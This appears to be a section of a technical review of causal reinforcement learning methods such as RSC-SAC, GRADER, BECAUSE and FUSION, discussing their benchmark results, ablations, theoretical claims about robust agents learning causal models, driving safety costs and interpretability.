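### Eight tasks with altered patterns

Ding and colleagues found no existing benchmark for this kind of correlation, so they built one with eight tasks. Four use Carla, a driving simulator, and four use Robosuite, which simulates robot arms. In four of the eight tasks, one of the correlated variables is irrelevant (a "distraction"). In the other four, both variables matter and the test recombines them (a "composition").

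| Task | Type | In training | In the shifted test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | Distraction | Many cars by day, none in the evening | The reverse |
| CarType | Distraction | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | The reverse |
| Lift | Distraction | Green cube on the left, red on the right | The reverse |
| Wipe | Distraction | The dirt's diagonal direction matches the side the cube is on | The reverse |
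| Behavior | Composition | The other car always accelerates | It always slows to block |
| Crossing | Composition | The pedestrian crosses on green | The pedestrian crosses on red |
| Stack | Composition | Cube and plate on the same side | On opposite sides |
| Door | Composition | Low handle on a near door, high on a far one | The reverse |

The scores in the next table are scaled so that 1 is the reward of ordinary SAC without a shift. "Best other method" is the highest score under the shift among six competing methods.

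| Task | SAC, shifted | Best other method, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, unshifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
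| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC wins every shifted test by a wide margin and loses little in ordinary conditions, although it learns more slowly than SAC. In five tasks, the shift does not measurably reduce its performance. This is better than Theorem 2 would suggest, because a hedging policy would have given up reward in the unshifted tests. These tasks seem to allow one policy that works in both conditions, and the altered data helps SAC find it.

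However, the tests suit the algorithm well, because most of them reverse a pairing of two variables and the swap rule produces reversed pairings. The Behavior task is a partial exception, since its test changes how the other driver acts. Each task is tested under one specific shift, so the scores don't measure worst-case performance over a set of shifts.

The competing methods are also weaker than they look. Two of them approximate robust MDPs by adding random noise to the states rather than training against a worst case. They did worse than plain SAC in Crossing, CarType and Lift, which supports the claim that unstructured noise helps little when a spurious correlation breaks. DBC, which tries to learn features unaffected by distractions, scored 0.01 on Door even without a shift, so its failure on the shifted version is not evidence that it lacks robustness.

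Ding and colleagues also tested whether a simpler fix would work as well, adding a penalty to SAC that pushes its networks to use fewer inputs. This helped with distractions, where the policy should ignore a variable such as the cube's color, but not with compositions, where it needs both variables.

They also removed parts of RSC-SAC and repeated three of the shifted tests:

| Version | Lift | Behavior | Crossing |
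| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Without the causal graph | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Without the transition model | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Without the confounder distribution | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The graph clearly matters. In Lift, the model without a graph generated cubes with mixed colors but lost the realistic spread of positions, while the model with a graph kept it. The last row is harder to interpret because it presumably refers to the swap rule, but the paper doesn't explain what replaced that rule. If that version had no swaps, more than half of the improvement over SAC in these tasks came from the causal model alone.

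RSC-SAC is useful when anywhere from about 20% to 70% of the data is altered. At 1%, it behaves like SAC and has no added robustness. Above 80%, it does badly in both conditions.

Ding and colleagues also tested RSC-SAC against Gaussian noise in Lift. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, RSC-SAC scored 0.94, close to the 0.96 of a method trained on noise of that size and well above SAC's 0.77. At 0.1, it had no advantage over SAC, scoring 0.44 to SAC's 0.46.

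All the tasks use short lists of state variables, from 12 numbers in most of the driving tasks to 110 in Stack. Ding and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that generative models could extend the method to richer inputs. Swapping one variable makes sense for a variable like brightness or a cube's color, but swapping one pixel of a camera image would change almost nothing.

### A later test

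The most direct follow-up is *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 60 tasks. Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi worked on both it and the 2023 paper. *Robust Gymnasium* compares RSC-SAC with DBC and ATLA, a method that trains against an adversary, on versions of the Door and Lift tasks with correlated changes. RSC-SAC's reward was the steadiest of the three during training, but Gu and colleagues noted that generating extra data may make it inefficient to train. The disturbances were present in both training and testing, so the comparison does not repeat the original experiment, in which the pattern changed only after training.

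## Whether causal structure makes agents safer and more trustworthy

GRADER and RSC-SAC both hold up better than most competitors when a training correlation breaks. To conclude that causal structure makes agents safer takes a longer argument, which runs through several of the group's papers and depends on four claims:

- Causal relations stay the same when correlations change. BECAUSE adopts this as a formal assumption.
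- An agent can learn those relations from data that is safe to collect. The BECAUSE paper offers its method for settings where trial and error is costly or impossible.
- An agent that keeps succeeding under changed conditions is safer. The same paper introduces the Crash task with a remark about driving safety, then scores only success.
- People can check an agent whose causal graph they can read. The 2022 paper counts interpretability among GRADER's benefits.

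### Do causal relations stay fixed?

BECAUSE assumes that the causal graph stays the same between training and use. Hidden conditions may differ, but no causal link may appear or disappear. Many real changes fit this assumption, such as a wet road, which lengthens the stopping distance but leaves the brake pedal able to affect speed. A brake failure doesn't fit, because it removes the link from pedal to speed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed graph may not suit long tasks or environments that keep changing.

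Wang and colleagues, who developed DSAP, go further and write that causal methods "often struggle in hard OOD scenarios", meaning tests far outside the training conditions. The only paper they cite for this is about communication between agents, and GRADER did better in their own tests than the claim suggests. In a wiping task, they raised the table's friction, which changes the strength of some effects but probably not which variables matter. GRADER succeeded 81.6% of the time, compared with 21.5% for plain SAC and 96.9% for DSAP. When they replaced the cube in a lifting task with a sphere, GRADER still succeeded 88.9% of the time. It did worse on a separate picking task, succeeding 65.5% of the time compared with DSAP's 91.8%. They did not test RSC-SAC or BECAUSE.

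An agent can also plan for changes in the causal relations themselves. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats each shift as an intervention on a causal model. The agent continually estimates both the current state and which version of the environment it is in. This relaxes the assumption that the environment stays fixed, but the agent still needs a causal model to represent the change.

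### Must a robust agent know causes?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) argue mathematically that robust agents need causal knowledge. They consider an agent that makes a single decision and knows how its environment has changed. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, including random mixtures of interventions. The agent's regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

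They prove that if regret is zero under every such change, the agent's choices almost always determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If regret is small but not zero, the error in the recovered probabilities is roughly proportional to the regret, and weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a car that cannot see the road must decide whether to brake. It earns 1 point for braking when there is a hazard or driving on when there is none, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter announces that, with probability q, someone has put a hazard on the road, and that otherwise the road is as usual. If hazards normally occur with probability h, the overall chance of a hazard is

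q + (1 − q)h

and the car should brake once this exceeds 1/2. If it starts to brake at q = 0.375, h must be 0.2. The experimenter then fills the road with artificial fog and repeats the test. If the switch now comes at q = 0.167, h has risen to 0.4, so fog causes hazards. Enough tests of this kind recover the whole graph.

The theorem assumes far more robustness than anyone has shown in the group's agents. The agent must be robust to every mixture of these interventions on every variable, whereas each RSC-SAC test used one specific shift. The theorem also excludes cases where the agent's action affects its utility by changing the environment, which rules out ordinary MDPs. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

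An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned its environment's transition probabilities. Those probabilities generally don't determine whether one variable causes another within the same time step, which an agent may need to know when the environment changes. Nayebi (2026) finds the same limit in *What Capable Agents Must Know* for agents that do well only on average and act partly at random. GRADER's tests mostly change the goal, so the stronger theorem about new environments doesn't directly apply to them.

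These theorems give no reason to prefer an explicit graph. They hold for any architecture, so a sufficiently robust large network would also have to contain the causal information, even with no graph in its design. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* adds that the 2024 theorem is about behavior, not internal structure. An outsider can reconstruct a graph from the agent's choices, but the agent need not use that graph, and the graph's contents depend on which variables the outsider asks about.

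The post also objects that real agents have to detect changes without being told. A researcher who helped prove the theorem replied in the comments that this is strictly harder than adapting to an announced change, so an agent that can do it must also have learned the causal model. This answers the second objection, but the post's first objection still stands.

The case for building in a graph therefore has to rest on experiments, such as those in which GRADER outperformed the version with every arrow. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) gives some further support. It takes several existing world models, which are learned simulators of an environment, adds a module that enforces a causal graph, and reports better generalization than non-causal versions.

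### Learning from logs: BECAUSE

A car that learned by trial and error in real traffic would endanger people while it gathered data. GRADER needs to act to gather data, and it failed at Unlock when its data came from random actions. BECAUSE (2024) instead uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from logged data.

Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden cause in such logs. The first affects both the state and the logged action. For example, an unrecorded siren may make other cars pull over and the driver slow down. The second kind, the only one in the 2023 paper, belongs to the environment and links the current state and action to the next state.

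BECAUSE writes the transition model as a product of three parts:

T(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M μ(s′)

Here φ turns the state and action into a list of features, μ does the same for the next state, and M is a matrix. If the entry in row i and column j is zero, feature i has no effect on feature j, so the pattern of zeros serves as the causal graph. BECAUSE uses independence tests like GRADER's to decide which entries to keep, and alternates between updating the matrix and the features. (The formal assumption states that M itself is the same in training and testing. Taken literally, that would leave no change in the transitions, so it presumably refers to the pattern of zeros.)

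To remove the influence of whoever produced the log, BECAUSE estimates a matrix for each batch of data and takes a weighted average:

M̄ = E[M(u_c) π_β(a | s, u_π)] / E[π_β(a | s, u_π)]

The policy that produced the log is π_β, and u_π and u_c are the hidden causes behind the logged actions and the environment. This formula doesn't seem to work. Suppose the road is slippery half the time and the log doesn't record when. The driver brakes 90% of the time when the road is slippery and 10% of the time when it is dry. Braking stops the car in time in half of the slippery cases and all of the dry ones.

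If the driver braked regardless of the road, the car would stop in time in 75% of cases. The weighted average is 55%, the same as the rate in the log, because most of the recorded braking happens on slippery roads. If the two hidden causes are independent, the weights cancel and the weighting step changes nothing. BECAUSE's good results therefore probably come from its other parts.

One of those parts is cautious planning. BECAUSE trains a second model to give high uncertainty scores to transitions unlike those in the log, and the planner subtracts this score from the expected reward. For example, the planner would choose an option with an expected reward of 7 and a score of 1 over an option with an expected reward of 10 and a score of 6, because the first nets 6 and the second nets 4.

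Lin and colleagues tested BECAUSE on Lift, Unlock and Crash with logs from random, medium and expert policies, for a total of nine tasks in familiar conditions and nine in changed ones. The table gives average success rates for BECAUSE and three altered versions of it.

| Version | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BECAUSE | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| Without cautious planning | 64.4% | 32.4% |
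| With every arrow ("Linear") | 57.9% | 33.2% |
| Graph estimated once, with no updates ("Full") | 39.3% | 25.2% |

The learned graph adds about 15 points over the version with every arrow in familiar conditions and about 10 in changed ones, so its benefit is not limited to changed conditions. The version that estimated its graph only once did worse than the version with every arrow, which suggests that a poor graph can be worse than none. Even the full method failed more than half the time in changed conditions.

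BECAUSE can also learn from images, which GRADER can't. Lin and colleagues compared BECAUSE with IFactor, which is also designed to separate relevant from irrelevant factors, in an image-based version of Unlock. The changed version of this environment has a different number of doors.

| Source of the log | BECAUSE, familiar | IFactor, familiar | BECAUSE, changed | IFactor, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
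| Random policy | 15.7% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Medium policy | 62.0% | 30.2% | 71.6% | 15.4% |
| Expert policy | 63.7% | 34.0% | 73.6% | 16.7% |

BECAUSE does well without ready-made variables when the log is reasonably good, but almost always fails when the log is random. Its small lead with the random log in the changed version is within the spread of the results.

The paper's performance guarantee has a similar limit. The possible loss shrinks with the square root of the number of records for each state and action that the best policy would visit, so four times the data halves it. There is no guarantee where the log has no records. Logs of careful driving seldom include the moments before a crash, so data that is safe to collect tends to have the fewest records of the situations where safety matters most.

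### Reward and harm

The two main papers evaluate agents by reward or success and set no limit on the harm they cause. In the Crash task, which BECAUSE also uses, a better causal model makes the agent better at causing collisions, so a correct causal graph can help an agent pursue harmful goals as well as harmless ones.

The group tested safety more directly in a driving study. *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced FUSION, which learns from driving logs to maximize reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. A collision or leaving the road adds 1 to the safety cost. Each time step above 40 km/h adds 0.02 for every km/h over 40.

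FUSION has two main parts. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, predicts the next state, reward, cost and action from earlier ones. Lin and colleagues call this part the causal world model. The other part, bisimulation learning, gives two states similar internal representations if they lead to similar rewards, costs and next states. It does not use an explicit graph.

The log contained 2,000 simulated drives by rule-based drivers, some more aggressive than others. Lin and colleagues tested FUSION in similar traffic and in traffic 1.5 times as dense, with a cost limit of 1 per trip. BCQ-Lag and CPQ are existing offline methods that also account for cost.

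| Method | Cost, similar traffic | Success, similar traffic | Reward, denser traffic | Cost, denser traffic | Success, denser traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FUSION | 0.52 | 90% | 117.4 | 0.90 | 82% |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.89 | 79% | 122.7 | 6.22 | 39% |
| CPQ | 1.05 | 0% | 7.5 | 0.71 | 0% |
| FUSION without the causal world model | 0.67 | 41% | 81.7 | 0.60 | 24% |
| FUSION without bisimulation learning | 3.46 | 58% | 90.3 | 5.60 | 8% |

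These results show that reward is not a reliable measure of safety. In denser traffic, BCQ-Lag earned slightly more reward than FUSION but had nearly seven times the safety cost. Low cost doesn't mean a method drives well either, since CPQ kept its cost down by lingering near the start. FUSION is the only method in the table that stayed within the cost limit and usually reached its destination.

It is less clear that explicit causal structure made FUSION safe. Removing the causal world model lowered the safety cost in denser traffic from 0.90 to 0.60, but the car then seldom reached its destination. Removing bisimulation learning, which uses no causal graph, raised the cost to 5.60. Most of the safety gain therefore came from bisimulation learning, while the causal world model mainly helped the car complete its trips.

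The cost figures are also an imperfect measure of crashes. A trip ends at the first collision or departure from the road, so large totals must come mostly from speeding. Fifty time steps at 60 km/h add 20 to the cost, as much as 20 collisions would. An average cost below 1 can still include trips that crashed, even though each of those trips has a cost of at least 1. FUSION failed on 18% of trips in denser traffic, and the averages don't separate crashes from trips that left the road or ran out of time. All the tests took place in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, and Lin and colleagues name this as a limitation.

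### Can people check the graph?

Ding and colleagues write that GRADER "provides interpretability by the explicitly discovered causal graph". This is reasonable, since an engineer could spot a mistake in a driving agent's graph, such as an arrow from the dashboard light to the hazard ahead, before the car reached the road. The variables need recognizable meanings for this to work, as they have in GRADER.

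The group's later methods give up some of this readability. BECAUSE draws its arrows between unnamed learned features, so an engineer can learn little from them. FUSION represents its causal links with attention weights, which measure how much the transformer uses each earlier input. Lin and colleagues point out that these weights are more concentrated with the causal world model than without it, and call the pattern interpretable. But a network can concentrate its attention on a misleading input, so concentrated weights don't necessarily reflect causal links.

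Wang and colleagues tested DSAP's interpretability by training it with a deliberately wrong graph. Success on the changed lifting task fell from 94.6% to 77.4%, which shows that the graph affects the agent's performance but not that a person can understand it. Ding and colleagues compared GRADER's graphs with the true ones, which tests their accuracy rather than their readability. A direct test of interpretability would give inspectors a set of agents, some with planted faults, and measure whether the graphs helped them find the faulty ones.

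Even a perfect causal graph shows an inspector only which variables affect which. The inspector also needs to know how strong those effects are, what the agent's goal is, and which action the planner will choose.

An agent can also be inspected without an explicit graph. Richens and colleagues extract a transition model from an agent by giving it either-or goals. For example, before taking an action 100 times from the same state, the agent must commit to one of two outcomes: the action leads to a given next state at most k times, or more than k times. If a skilled agent changes its choice at around k = 30, the probability of that next state is about 30%. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, this method produced accurate models on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

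The method needs no access to the agent's internals, but its accuracy guarantee is weak for rare events, which include many serious accidents. If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 steps, the estimate of a 30% probability is guaranteed to be within about 7 percentage points. For a 0.1% probability, the maximum error is about 0.5 points, nearly five times the probability itself.

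One advantage of an explicit structural causal model is that it can represent what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities does not, in general, reveal this. To determine whether braking would have prevented a crash, for example, an accident investigator also needs a model of the noise, including how the same chance events would have played out under each action.
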